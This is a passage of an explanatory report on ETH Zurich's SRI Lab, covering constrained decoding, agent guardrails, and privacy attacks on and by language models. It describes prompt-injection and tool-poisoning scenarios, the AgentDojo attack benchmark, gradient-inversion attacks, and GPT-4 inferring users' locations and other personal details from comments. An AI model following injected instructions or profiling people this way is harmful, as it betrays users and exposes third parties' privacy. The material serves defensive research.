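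Vechev had also worked with older kinds of language model. In 2014 he published *Code completion with statistical language models* with Veselin Raychev and Eran Yahav, and a 2017 paper dealt with models that predict text one character at a time. Certifying neural networks was itself a new subject for the group in 2018. Its 2017 papers were mostly about analysing programs and configuring computer networks.

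### Newcomers and veterans

The first two language-model papers in the table, both from 2023, came from people who were already in the lab. LMQL has three authors, including Fischer and Beurer-Kellner. Fischer had worked on certification since at least 2020 and co-wrote the paper on SABR, the small-box training method. Beurer-Kellner had worked on bug detectors and on configuring computer networks. The other paper, by Jingxuan He and Vechev, was about making models write more or less secure code. Jingxuan He had applied machine learning to programs since 2018, so he was using a new kind of model on a subject he already studied.

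By 2024 the authorship was more mixed. Nine of that year's fourteen language-model papers had a first author who does not appear in Vechev's list before 2023. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work. Only two of the first authors, Robin Staab and Nikola Jovanović, had published on certification before, but twelve of the fourteen papers had at least one author besides Vechev who had.

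Müller is the clearest example of a veteran changing subject. He came from aerospace engineering and was a doctoral student from January 2021 to April 2024. According to his page at the SRI Lab, he led its research on certification for two years, including two collaborations with industry. He also co-organised an international competition for programs that verify neural networks in 2022 and was the lead organiser of a workshop on the subject in 2023. All seven papers he lists for 2021 and 2022 are about certification or the competition. Of the eight he lists for 2024, two are about certification and five are about language models, including work on detecting contamination and on decoding, the step that turns a model's scores into text.

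Three of his four papers from 2025 are still about certification. Two of these had been available as preprints since 2024, so the overlap was probably shorter than it looks.

Staab changed subject earlier in his career. He wrote his bachelor's and master's theses at the lab, and his early papers there covered recovering data from training updates and certifying networks that compute their output by repeating a step until the result settles. He began his doctorate in July 2023. By October he and three colleagues had posted a study of how language models infer personal details from what people write. His page at the SRI Lab lists several later papers on privacy and watermarks, and Vechev's list has no certification paper co-written by Staab after 2023. Jovanović made a similar move, from *On the Paradox of Certified Training* to research on stealing watermarks.

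Not all of the lab's certification researchers moved to language models. Timon Gehr was the first author of *AI2*, the paper that began the lab's work on certification. The SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* lists him as currently a senior scientist, and his two published papers with Vechev in 2024 and 2025 are about quantum computing.

Many of the newcomers had already written theses at the lab. Its *thesis topics* page lists Staab, Jovanović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Müller as former thesis students, along with Jasper Dekoninck and Niels Mündler, who between them were first authors of four of the fourteen papers of 2024. The lab was recruiting doctoral students from its own master's students, so the thesis topics it offered affected what its next researchers worked on.

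Mündler had a background in formal methods. Before his doctorate, he won a best-paper award for using a proof assistant to prove the correctness of a B+-tree, a structure that databases use to find records quickly. All the papers on his SRI Lab page are about language models and code, but he has not rejected proofs, since he invites students who know formal methods to apply them to language models. Thibaud Gloaguen, by contrast, had studied statistics and was already working on watermarks when he joined as a doctoral student in May 2025, according to his lab page.

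### Certification after the turn

Yuhao Mao is the main exception among the newcomers. He began his doctorate in September 2023, just before most of the lab's new work was about language models. All six papers on his SRI Lab page are about certification, so a new student could evidently still choose that subject.

However, the type of certification paper had changed. In 2021 most papers extended proofs to new cases, such as rotated images, point clouds from 3D scanners, recurrent networks and image segmentation. Of the five certification papers in the table for 2024 and 2025, four analyse or compare existing methods: a theory of what convex relaxations can express, a study of IBP, the CTBENCH comparison, and the argument against average certified radius. Only one proposes a new training method, which smooths the loss.

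The study of IBP helps to explain why certified training lowers accuracy. In Mao's summary, training with IBP changes a network so that the crude intervals become much more accurate for it. Making the intervals exact would constrain the network very strongly, leaving it less freedom to fit the data.

New methods continued to appear. In December 2025, Chenhao Sun, Mao and Vechev posted a preprint on dual randomized smoothing. Ordinary randomized smoothing uses the same noise strength σ for every picture, although the best strength can differ between pictures. The radius is σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), where *p* is the winning label's share of the noisy copies, and raising σ usually lowers *p*. Suppose that at σ = 0.25 two pictures both have *p* = 0.99, which gives each a radius of 0.58. If raising σ to 1 lowers *p* to 0.70 for the first picture and 0.95 for the second, the first radius shrinks to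 0.52 and the second grows to 1.64.

Dual smoothing uses one model to choose the noise level for each picture and another to classify it. As in ACES, the choice needs its own guarantee, here because the formula holds only if the noise is the same throughout the region. The certificate is valid only where both the chosen noise level and the predicted label provably stay the same.

Even in this line of research, some people now also work on language models. A new doctoral student at the SRI Lab lists two 2026 preprints with Sun as a co-author, one on the cost of AI agents that prove theorems and one on MathArena, the lab's platform for testing language models on mathematics. Balauca moved from smoothing the loss in certified training to working on MixAT.

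Mao has meanwhile worked on the question that the earlier theorems left open, whether multi-neuron relaxations escape the limits of single-neuron ones. Mao reports that they do not fully escape them, since even very powerful versions fail to prove some true claims, however much computing time they get. A verifier can get round this by rewriting the network in a mathematically equivalent form that is easier to analyse, or by dividing the inputs into smaller regions and analysing each one separately, much as branch-and-bound does.

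## Tools that constrain what a language model or agent does

The lab's first tools for language models put an ordinary program between the network's proposed tokens, any of which may be wrong, and the output. Certification analyses what a network can compute over a whole region of inputs, whereas such a program can guarantee some properties of every finished output without analysing the network's weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. But the guarantee covers only what the program can check, which is the form of a text or the rules for an action.

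The ideas behind these tools come from programming languages, Vechev's earlier field. A parser checks whether a text is a well-formed program. A type checker rejects programs that confuse one kind of data with another, such as numbers with text. A runtime monitor watches a running program and stops it when it breaks a rule. All three have counterparts in the language-model work of the lab or of the company some of its members founded.

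### Prompts as programs

LMQL, the Language Model Query Language, comes from Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022), in *Prompting Is Programming*. It turns a prompt into a short program, in a syntax close to Python, with gaps for the model to fill. A small query could look like this:

```
argmax
    "Ada was born on 1 January 1990.\n"
    "On 2 January 2022, her age in years is [AGE]"
from "EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B"
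where int(AGE)
```

The first line makes LMQL pick the most likely token at each step. The model receives the quoted text and fills the gap marked AGE, and the last line requires the result to be an integer. A query can also contain loops, conditions and calls to other programs. For example, it can look something up on Wikipedia in the middle of an answer, and the model then continues from the result.

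The simple way to get an integer is to let the model write, check the text afterwards and start again if the check fails. Every failed attempt costs time or money. LMQL checks before each token instead. Suppose the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*). LMQL computes a mask *m*, which is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest, and picks the next token from the rescaled probabilities

$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_u m(u)\,p(u)}.$$

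If the model gives "thirty" a probability of 0.5, "32" 0.3, "3" 0.1 and "about" 0.1, the integer constraint removes "thirty" and "about". The probability of "32" then rises to 0.75 and that of "3" to 0.25.

To compute the mask, LMQL must detect when a constraint can no longer be satisfied. It therefore labels each value in the constraint as fixed, free to change, only able to grow or only able to shrink. The number of words in an answer can only grow, so if the limit is "fewer than 40 words", an answer that has reached 40 can never satisfy it. LMQL then works out how each possible next token would affect the constraint. If the answer has to be "Stephen Hawking" and the text so far is "Steph", the mask allows only tokens that match the start of "en Hawking".

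LMQL's masking resembles abstract interpretation because it uses a coarse description of all the ways the text could continue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proved that the mask never blocks a token that could still lead to a valid output. However, it may allow tokens that can't, much as an interval can be too wide. If LMQL picks one of these, it has to go back and try another.

In case studies, LMQL reduced the number of tokens a user would pay for by 26 to 85 percent, compared with generating text in chunks and checking each chunk. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. One case also shows that constraining the form of an answer doesn't ensure it is correct. The problem asks for a painter's sales this month, given that she charges $60 for a large picture and $30 for a small one, sold eight large and four small ones last month, and sold twice as many this month. The LMQL query passed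 each calculation to a calculator, which correctly returned 480 and 120, and required the final answer to be an integer. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, answered 480, which met that requirement, but the correct answer is 1,200.

### How masks can distort the answer

A mask can also make a good answer worse. JSON is a common text format for exchanging data, in which Ada's age might appear as `{"age": 32}`. A JSON integer is an optional minus sign followed by either a single 0 or a digit from 1 to 9 and any number of further digits. A small automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads characters, can enforce this rule. It accepts no more digits after an initial 0, which rules out 032, but after any other first digit it accepts more digits or the end of the number. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) shows how to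 list in advance which tokens such a machine can read from each state, so finding the mask takes only a quick lookup.

Tokens do not follow the units of the grammar. Suppose the output so far is `{"age": 3` and the vocabulary contains the token `2}`, which completes the number and closes the object. The model gives this token a probability of 0.90, the digit `2` alone 0.04 and the brace `}` alone 0.06. All three are legal, but a naive mask that handles one grammatical unit at a time blocks `2}` because it spans both the number and the brace. The probability of `2` then rises to 0.4 and that of `}` to 0.6, so a program that always picks the most likely token writes the brace. The result, `{"age": 3}`, is valid JSON, but without the mask the program would have written `{"age": 32}`.

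Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, found the same fault in real outputs. In one, the model's most likely token combined a space with a quotation mark. The naive mask allowed each character alone but not the combined token, so the model produced a tab instead, and the rest of the text differed from what it would otherwise have written. They call a method "minimally invasive" if the constrained model can still produce every valid output of the unconstrained model.

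Their algorithm, DOMINO, does this by preparing a tree for every state of the automaton. The tree records which grammatical units each token would finish, continue or begin. During generation, a parser removes the branches that the grammar forbids at that point. The token `2}` stays in the mask because it finishes an integer and adds a closing brace, which is legal here.

The researchers tested the effect of constraints on 400 school mathematics problems, with answers in JSON, using the open model Mistral 7B. Without constraints, the model solved 41.5 percent. With naive masking it solved 30.8 percent, or about 43 fewer problems, and with DOMINO it solved 41.8 percent, just one problem more than without constraints. With a partial fix that looked only one unit further ahead than naive masking, it solved just 10 percent.

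A strict format can speed up generation. When the next few tokens are easy to predict, such as the field names in a fixed JSON layout, DOMINO proposes several at once and the model checks them together. This produced up to 77 percent more text per second than unconstrained generation. For C code, which is harder to predict, DOMINO was slower than unconstrained generation.

### Types

Language models that write code have less trouble with grammar than with types, which state what kind of data each variable holds. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) examined generated code that failed to compile in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. It found that 94 percent of the errors were type errors and the other 6 percent were grammatical.

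In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and the function `parseInt` expects text. The grammar allows `, 10)` next, but that would pass the number to the function without converting it to text. The continuation `.toString()` works because it converts the number first.

At each step, the method asks whether the program so far, plus the proposed token, can still become a complete and well-typed program. If *L* is the set of all such programs, every partial program must stay in the set

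$$L^p = \{\, s : \text{there is some } s' \text{ such that } ss' \in L \,\}.$$

An ordinary compiler cannot tell whether an unfinished program can still be completed into one that type-checks, because it rejects almost every unfinished program. Mündler and colleagues built an automaton that tracks the declared variables, their types and the type each function must return. A search then looks for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one. For example, it can get from a number to text by accessing `.toString` and calling it.

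The partial program must remain completable because the method never deletes a token, so accepting one that made completion impossible would waste all later work. The empty program is completable, each accepted token keeps it completable, and the model may stop only when the program is complete and well typed. Every program that finishes is therefore well typed. To ensure that the search ends, the method ignores very complicated types, so it may block some valid programs. LMQL's masks have the opposite problem and let through some outputs that cannot be validly completed.

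The experiments used six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion weights and two collections of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote code from a description, compile errors fell by 74.8 percent on HumanEval and 56.0 percent on MBPP. Perfect grammar checking alone would have removed 9.0 and 4.8 percent of the errors, respectively. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5 percent relative to its starting value. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, it rose from 69.5 to 71.2 percent on HumanEval.

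How much a constraint helps depends on how capable the model already is. With Gemma 2 27B, the constraints made 26 failed programs compile, and 17 of these were also correct. For the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, the published rates imply that 99 more programs compiled but only about 15 more were correct, because most of the newly compiling programs had other errors.

These figures do not show whether the constraints would damage programs that compile without them. The checker covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used the constraints only to regenerate the others. A program that does not compile cannot pass any test, so this procedure could not lower correctness.

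Many compile errors remained because the guarantee covers only programs the model finishes writing. CodeLlama 34B, for example, began a call to a sorting function on a number. The constraint blocked the call, and the model then kept adding conversions to text without finishing the line. Checking raised the median time per exercise by about 39 percent on HumanEval and 52 percent on MBPP.

### Text with gaps

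The methods described so far assume that a model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of empty slots and fill them in any order, so a half-finished program may have an end but no middle. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) ask whether the gaps can be filled to produce valid text. For example, `int □() { □2; }` can be completed as `int main() {return 2;}`.

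All possible fillings of a text with gaps form a regular language, a set of texts that a simple automaton can recognise. The rules of C++ or JSON require a context-free grammar, which can also describe nested brackets. By a classical result, the overlap between a regular language and a context-free one has its own context-free grammar, and a program can check whether the overlap is empty. If it is, the method rejects the proposed token. Speed was the difficult part, because the combined grammar can grow with the cube of the automaton's size. The method therefore explores only the parts that can produce actual text. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, credits this method as the first to enforce context-free grammars on diffusion models.

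If the model's proposals keep failing, or it runs out of room, the program inserts a valid filling itself. The resulting output can still be wrong. In one test, models had to translate descriptions of molecules into SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. With constraints and automatic completion, more than 99 percent of each model's outputs were valid SMILES, but no model gave the right molecule more than 3.4 percent of the time.

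### Advice during generation

A constrained decoder can block the next token but cannot correct an earlier one. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the programming language Rust, which does not let a program change data while another part of the program still needs an old reference to it. In the paper's example, a model writes code that stores a reference to the start of a message on line 2, deletes that part of the message on line 3 and tries to use the reference on line 4. A constrained decoder would intervene only on line 4, where it would block the natural next character and push the model towards an odd but legal continuation. The sensible repair is to make a copy on line 2.

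Generative compilation sends the model an error message instead of masking tokens. A small program, the sealor, turns the unfinished code into a complete program by closing its brackets and inserting placeholders that fit any type. The ordinary Rust compiler then checks the result, and if it finds an error, the model starts again with the error message. The sealor has about 5,000 lines of code. Rewriting the relevant part of the Rust compiler to handle partial programs would be impractical because it has more than 600,000 lines. The method also works with commercial models that do not expose their token probabilities, which masking requires.

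The sealor should never cause a false alarm about code that still has a valid continuation. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove this for a small core language and argued it informally for Rust itself. The check at first misses some code that has no valid continuation. For instance, it has to accept a call to an undefined function, because the definition may come later in the file.

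The experiments had seven models translate C libraries to Rust and use library functions that had recently changed. Without feedback, 65.9 percent of the outputs failed to compile. Feedback on finished files reduced this to 20.7 percent, and adding feedback during generation reduced it to 13.1 percent. The median error message came three lines after the mistake, compared with 89 lines when the compiler checked only finished files. Correctness usually improved too, though the smallest model did worse on one of the two tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because the model may respond badly to the feedback, the method does not guarantee that the final program compiles.

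The next table compares the form and content of outputs in the experiments by Mündler and colleagues on types and on diffusion models, and by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues on Rust. Each pair gives the percentage without the tool and then with it. The first pair in the TypeScript row is calculated from the published error counts.

| Tool and task | Model | Valid form | Correct content |
|---|---|---|---|
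| Type constraints, TypeScript (HumanEval) | Gemma 2 2B | 83.8 → 93.1 | 29.1 → 30.2 |
| Grammar constraints, C++ | DreamCoder 7B | 11.0 → 99.2 | 3.7 → 5.2 |
| Grammar constraints, JSON | Dream 7B | 22.4 → 100.0 | 7.4 → 14.3 |
| Grammar constraints, molecules | DreamCoder 7B | 73.1 → 100.0 | 3.4 → 3.4 |
| Compiler feedback, C to Rust | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.2 → 97.4 | 32.0 → 62.3 |

In the molecule row, making every output well-formed did not improve correctness. In the Rust row, correctness nearly doubled, because a strong model's programs often had the right logic but broke Rust's rules. The model could also revise its program in response to compiler messages, which a mask does not allow. Even so, about 35 of every 100 translations compiled but failed their tests. Tests can also miss faults, including security holes, which the lab studied separately.

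### When the output is an action

An agent's output includes calls to tools, such as a request to send an e-mail or transfer money. Constrained decoding can ensure that each call has the right fields with the right types, but a correctly formatted call can still be harmful, such as one that sends a company's calendar to an attacker.

Prompt injection exploits this gap. A user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, one of the messages contains an instruction to forward private data, and the agent follows it. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's e-mail as a single sequence of tokens, and only its learned behaviour distinguishes instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness, when programs pasted text from users into commands. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no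 such separate channel, and training it to ignore suspicious instructions makes it less likely to follow them but doesn't rule it out.

In tool poisoning, someone who publishes a tool hides hostile instructions in its description. An agent reads these descriptions before it starts work to learn what its tools do. The user may see only a name and a short summary before approving the tool, while the model reads the full description. The hidden text can change how the agent uses other tools, even if it never calls the poisoned one. A provider can also rewrite a description after the user has approved it, so a system can guard against this by comparing each description with the approved version.

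### Rules for a record of actions

Marc Fischer and Luca Beurer-Kellner, two of LMQL's three authors, went on to work on these problems at Invariant Labs, a company they later sold. Its team page lists Fischer as chief executive and Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer, with Vechev and Florian Tramèr, who leads ETH's SPY Lab, as advisers.

The company's Guardrails software checks rules against the record of what an agent has done: the messages, the tool calls and their results. A rule describes a forbidden pattern in that record. For example, an operator might forbid an agent that has read the inbox from writing to anyone outside the company. If *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the events in order, the software blocks event *e*<sub>*j*</sub> when

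$$\text{there is an } i < j \text{ such that } e_i \text{ reads the inbox and } e_j \text{ sends mail outside.}$$

The check has to happen before the call goes through, since afterwards it could only report the damage.

Checking the whole record of an agent's calls makes more rules possible than checking each call alone. If a bank's agent may transfer no more than 1,000 francs in total, a limit on single calls would still allow three transfers of 900 francs each. A rule that adds up the transfers in the record would stop the second one. This applies the old idea of a runtime monitor to a program whose next step nobody can predict.

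Like a certificate, such a rule holds regardless of the model's goals. If the software controls every route by which mail can leave, the model cannot send the forbidden message even if it is misaligned or following an injected instruction, so the operator does not have to trust the model on this point.

But the operator has to think of the right rule. An agent that may not send external email might still put the same data in a shared calendar entry or a web request. The inbox rule is also blunt, because it depends on the order of events and not on where the information came from. It would stop an agent from confirming a dinner reservation just because the agent had read an unrelated message an hour earlier. If the operator makes an exception for restaurants, an attacker can try to exploit it. An agent that follows the rules can still give false advice, delete the wrong draft or pay the wrong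 supplier.

Guardrails can also call detectors that try to recognise injected instructions or personal data. These detectors are usually trained models that can miss some cases, so a rule that depends on one is only as reliable as the detector, even though the rule itself is exact.

### Testing tools and agents

Agents also fail without an attacker. In March 2025, according to dblp, Ivan Milev, Mislav Balunović, Maximilian Baader and Vechev posted ToolFuzz, which tests the tools that agents use. Fuzzing is an old method of finding bugs by feeding a program many varied inputs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes ToolFuzz as combining fuzzing with a language model that writes the queries.

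The faults ToolFuzz looks for are often in a tool's documentation. If a weather tool's description doesn't specify that it needs a city name rather than a postcode, a sensible user request can lead the agent to make a call that crashes. A crash is easy to detect. It is worse if the tool accepts the postcode but returns the weather for another place, which the agent then reports with confidence. ToolFuzz searches for both kinds of fault but, like any attack, cannot prove that none remain.

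*AgentDojo* (2024), which Tramèr's group built with Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, became the standard test for deliberate attacks. Vechev is not an author, so the counts of his publications above exclude it. AgentDojo places an agent in a simulated office, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, where it can read and change data through tools. It began with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread mail, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. By June 2026 there were more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

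The attacker's text appears where untrusted material would normally be, such as the body of an e-mail. When the agent has finished, a fixed program checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the e-mail or moved the money, so the score does not depend on another language model's judgment.

AgentDojo also gives the attacker's tasks to the agent as ordinary user requests. This is necessary because an agent can appear secure when it simply lacks the skill to carry out an attack. If an agent completes 30 percent of the injected tasks, but only 40 percent of the same tasks when the user asks directly, it has fallen for most of the attacks it could carry out. A more skilled agent that also completes 30 percent of the injected tasks might have resisted most of the attacks within its ability.

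The agents of 2024 failed many ordinary tasks even when nobody attacked them, and the attacks achieved only some of their goals. The paper described its attacks and defences as relatively simple and predicted that stronger ones would follow.

Even a perfect score on AgentDojo would be weak evidence of safety, because attackers look for cases the benchmark doesn't include. They can reword a failed instruction until it works, and they can automate the rewording.

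By 2026 researchers were also asking whether such scores rank models reliably. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models from six providers, in all four settings, and found substantial differences in behaviour between them. It compared two attack surfaces (routes by which hostile text can reach an agent) to test whether the models that are safer on one are also safer on the other. The title implies that a score on one surface is not enough to choose a model by.

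## Attacks on privacy

The lab's best-known privacy attack uses an off-the-shelf language model to infer where people live from their online writing. Its earlier attacks on federated learning required much more detailed knowledge of how neural networks compute.

### What a gradient reveals

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to each participant, such as a hospital or a phone. The participant computes how the model's weights should change to fit its own data better and returns only that list of changes, called the gradient. The method's main appeal is that the data stay with the participant.

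A small calculation shows the weakness. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding *x*. An early layer multiplies the embedding by weights, and the gradient for those weights is the embedding times an error signal. If *x* is (2, −1, 3) and the error signal for one output is 0.1, the gradient for that output's weights is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), which is the embedding at a tenth of its size. For a text of *b* tokens, the contributions add up to

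$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{b} x_i\, g_i^{\top},$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* holds the error signals for token *i*. The server receives only the sum, so an attacker there has to take it apart.

*LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) recovers text from gradients by trial and error. The attack starts from random embeddings and adjusts them until they produce nearly the same gradient as the original text. Word order is hard to recover because "weather is nice" and "nice weather is" can give similar gradients, so LAMP uses a second language model to score how natural each order is. Against BERT, a Google model often used to classify text, LAMP scored 89.6 out of 100 for recovering the words of short sentences and 51.9 for recovering pairs of neighbouring words. The best earlier attack scored 78.9 and 10.2. On longer film reviews, LAMP's scores fell to 64.7 and 16.3.

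*DAGER* (2024) replaced the trial and error with a test that is exact under stated conditions. Every column of *G* is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the text. If embeddings had three numbers and the text had two tokens, all the mixtures would lie in one plane, and the embedding of a token not in the text would almost never lie in it. DAGER tests every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, and keeps those that pass. A similar test on the next layer, where each input depends on all the tokens so far, then rebuilds the sentences token by token.

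The test works only if the text has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers and the tokens' error signals are linearly independent, which they usually are in practice. Larger models have longer embeddings and therefore leak more. GPT-2's embeddings have 768 numbers, and DAGER recovered batches of 32 film reviews almost perfectly but failed at 64. With Llama 2 7B, whose embeddings have 4,096, it still scored 99.7 at 128 reviews. BERT is harder to attack because it processes text in both directions, so the attacker can't build a sentence from its first word. DAGER's score on BERT fell to 37.1 with eight reviews at once.

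Participants can defend themselves by adding noise to their gradients. If they also cap the size of each gradient, differential privacy gives them a formal guarantee, but the model becomes less accurate, as in certified training. At the highest noise level that Balunović and colleagues tried, a quality score for the trained model dropped from 0.557 to 0.364, yet one version of LAMP still scored 69.6 for recovering words. The test did not cap the gradients, so it does not refute the guarantee, but it shows that noise alone can badly degrade a model before it protects the data. *DAGER* left such defences to later work. It is also unclear how often these attacks would succeed outside the laboratory. *SoK* (2025), a survey for the USENIX Security conference, describes them as effective under ideal settings and little studied on practical systems.

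In February 2023, the lab won first place and $60,000 among the red teams in a US government contest for privacy-enhancing technologies. The red teams attacked systems that other contestants had built to let banks detect financial crime, or health authorities forecast infections, without pooling their data. According to *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge*, the official record from NIST, the US standards institute, the lab's team exposed with near-perfect accuracy a confidential flag held by the banks. It also showed that the infection forecasts were no better than those of more private models trained locally.

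*The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (Dekoninck and Dimitrov, 2023) reported that the red team had significantly compromised every competition entry it examined. The systems used advanced cryptography, but many were flawed because their designers had misunderstood the requirements or how the parties would interact. A proof about one component offers little protection against such mistakes.

### Inferring personal details from comments

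In an online forum comment, a user complains about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The user doesn't say where they live, but OpenAI's GPT-4 named Melbourne, a city particularly associated with hook turns, which are right turns made from the left-hand lane.

The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev, 2023). All of them except Staab had been on the prize-winning red team. Research on privacy and language models had mostly dealt with memorisation, where a model repeats private text from its training data. Inference is a wider threat because it works on any text that someone gives the model.

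In this threat model, the attacker tries to infer personal attributes from a collection of texts by different people, perhaps copied from a forum or taken from a leak, and needs only ordinary access to an existing model. Unlike older profiling software, which needed labelled examples for each attribute, the attack requires no training. A few attributes can be enough to find a person's name, since location, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify about half of the US population.

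Staab and colleagues tested this on 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016. They tried nine models on eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5 percent of the labels and a correct answer among its first three guesses for 95.2 percent. The top-three figure is less meaningful for an attribute like sex, which has few possible answers and accounts for about a quarter of the labels. GPT-4's first guess was right 86.2 percent of the time for location, where it had no list of options to choose from. It did worst on income, at 62.5 percent. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51 percent for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66 percent for the largest.

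According to the paper, the attack is roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human labelling. People took about 112 hours to label the dataset, which implies a little under half an hour for the attack. Much of the speed-up comes from running many copies of the model at once. GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds on a single profile, compared with a few minutes for a person.

The models' safeguards blocked few requests. Google's blocked 10.7 percent, often because a comment touched on a subject such as domestic violence, and Meta's blocked none. Staab and colleagues also simulated friendly conversations in which a chatbot steered the user towards personal details. A second model played the user, with instructions not to reveal those details, and the chatbot still inferred 59.2 percent of them correctly.

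### What the 85 percent measures

The 85 percent is the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer, using search engines in hard cases and the names of the forums, which the models did not see. They did not ask the Reddit users whether the models' guesses were true.

Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, but the test used only the 1,066 that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about. For the rest, the results don't show how often GPT-4 would have made confident guesses without evidence. An attacker can't easily tell such guesses from well-founded ones.

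Some of GPT-4's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. When two labellers worked on the same part of the dataset, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4 scored 92.7 percent on those 222. A label that both labellers and the model agree on can still be wrong if all three rely on the same stereotype.

The lab's follow-up gives an idea of how fallible such labels are. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) invented 300 people, gave each a set of attributes, and had language models write 7,823 forum comments as these people without stating the attributes outright. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, can be published without exposing anyone. People who tried to tell its comments from real ones were right 51.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

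The attributes were fixed in advance, so the human labels could be checked against them, and only 83 percent matched. If the Reddit labels were no better, 85 percent agreement would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 68 percent, if the model agreed with every wrong label, and 98 percent, if the model was right in nearly every disagreement. The real range is probably narrower, since the Reddit test dropped the labels people were unsure of.

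SynthPAI keeps only labels that match the invented person. GPT-4 scored 76 percent on these labels, and the 18 models tested ranked much as they had on real comments. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how users try to judge what a model can infer about them, took its texts from SynthPAI and called it the only public dataset for the purpose. SynthPAI is an imperfect substitute for real comments, however, because its invented users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts, as *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out.

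*Beyond Memorization* also tests GPT-4 on data that the lab did not label. On 1,900 Twitter profiles from a 2018 profiling competition, GPT-4 identified the author's gender in 90.2 percent of cases. The best specialised entry had reached 82.2 percent, though on a different sample. GPT-4 therefore does have this ability, although the 85 percent figure is not a precise measure of it.

### Anonymisation

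The obvious defence is to delete the revealing words. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure, set to remove every place, date, age, organisation and number it could find. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to about 55 percent. The tool worked best when people had stated a fact openly, and there accuracy on the attributes it covers dropped from 85.0 to 43.9 percent. Where a reader had to reason from context, it only dropped from 77.9 to 64.2 percent. (The paper reports an even smaller drop for the very hardest cases, but its counts imply only 13 labels there, so the drop amounts to one label.)

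A language model can infer from a mention of a hook turn that the writer may live in Melbourne, a clue that a tool looking for place names would miss. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of attack as part of a defence. One model tries to infer the writer's attributes and gives its reasons, a second rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the two repeat this for several rounds. GPT-4 then tries to infer the attributes from the finished text. On 426 Reddit profiles, it correctly inferred 86.7 percent of the labels from the original text, 66.3 percent after anonymization with Azure and 41.6 percent after five rounds of rewriting. When the rewriting was done without the first model's feedback, GPT-4's accuracy after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher.

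Each round also removes some of what the author wanted to say. The table shows ratings from 50 participants, who scored rewritten synthetic texts from 0 to 1. Its last two rows give the percentage of cities and countries that GPT-4 could still infer from the Reddit comments.

| | Azure | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Original meaning kept | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
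| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| City inferred (%) | 24.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Country inferred (%) | 59.2 | 61.8 | 46.1 | 46.1 |

Rewriting beats deletion in nearly every row of the table. But the texts lost a noticeable part of their meaning between the first and third rounds, and GPT-4 still identified almost half of the countries correctly. Some guesses remain possible because they depend only on the topic. For example, if someone asks which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will guess that the author is a woman even when nothing else in the text suggests it, and the only way to prevent that guess is to remove the topic from the text.

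This defence has no certificate. A low score means that one attacker failed, but a stronger model, or a person with background knowledge, may succeed years later if the text is still online. Staab and colleagues acknowledge this and would like real guarantees, but note that these have proved difficult even for tables of data, where it is much clearer what needs to be hidden.

### From attributes to names

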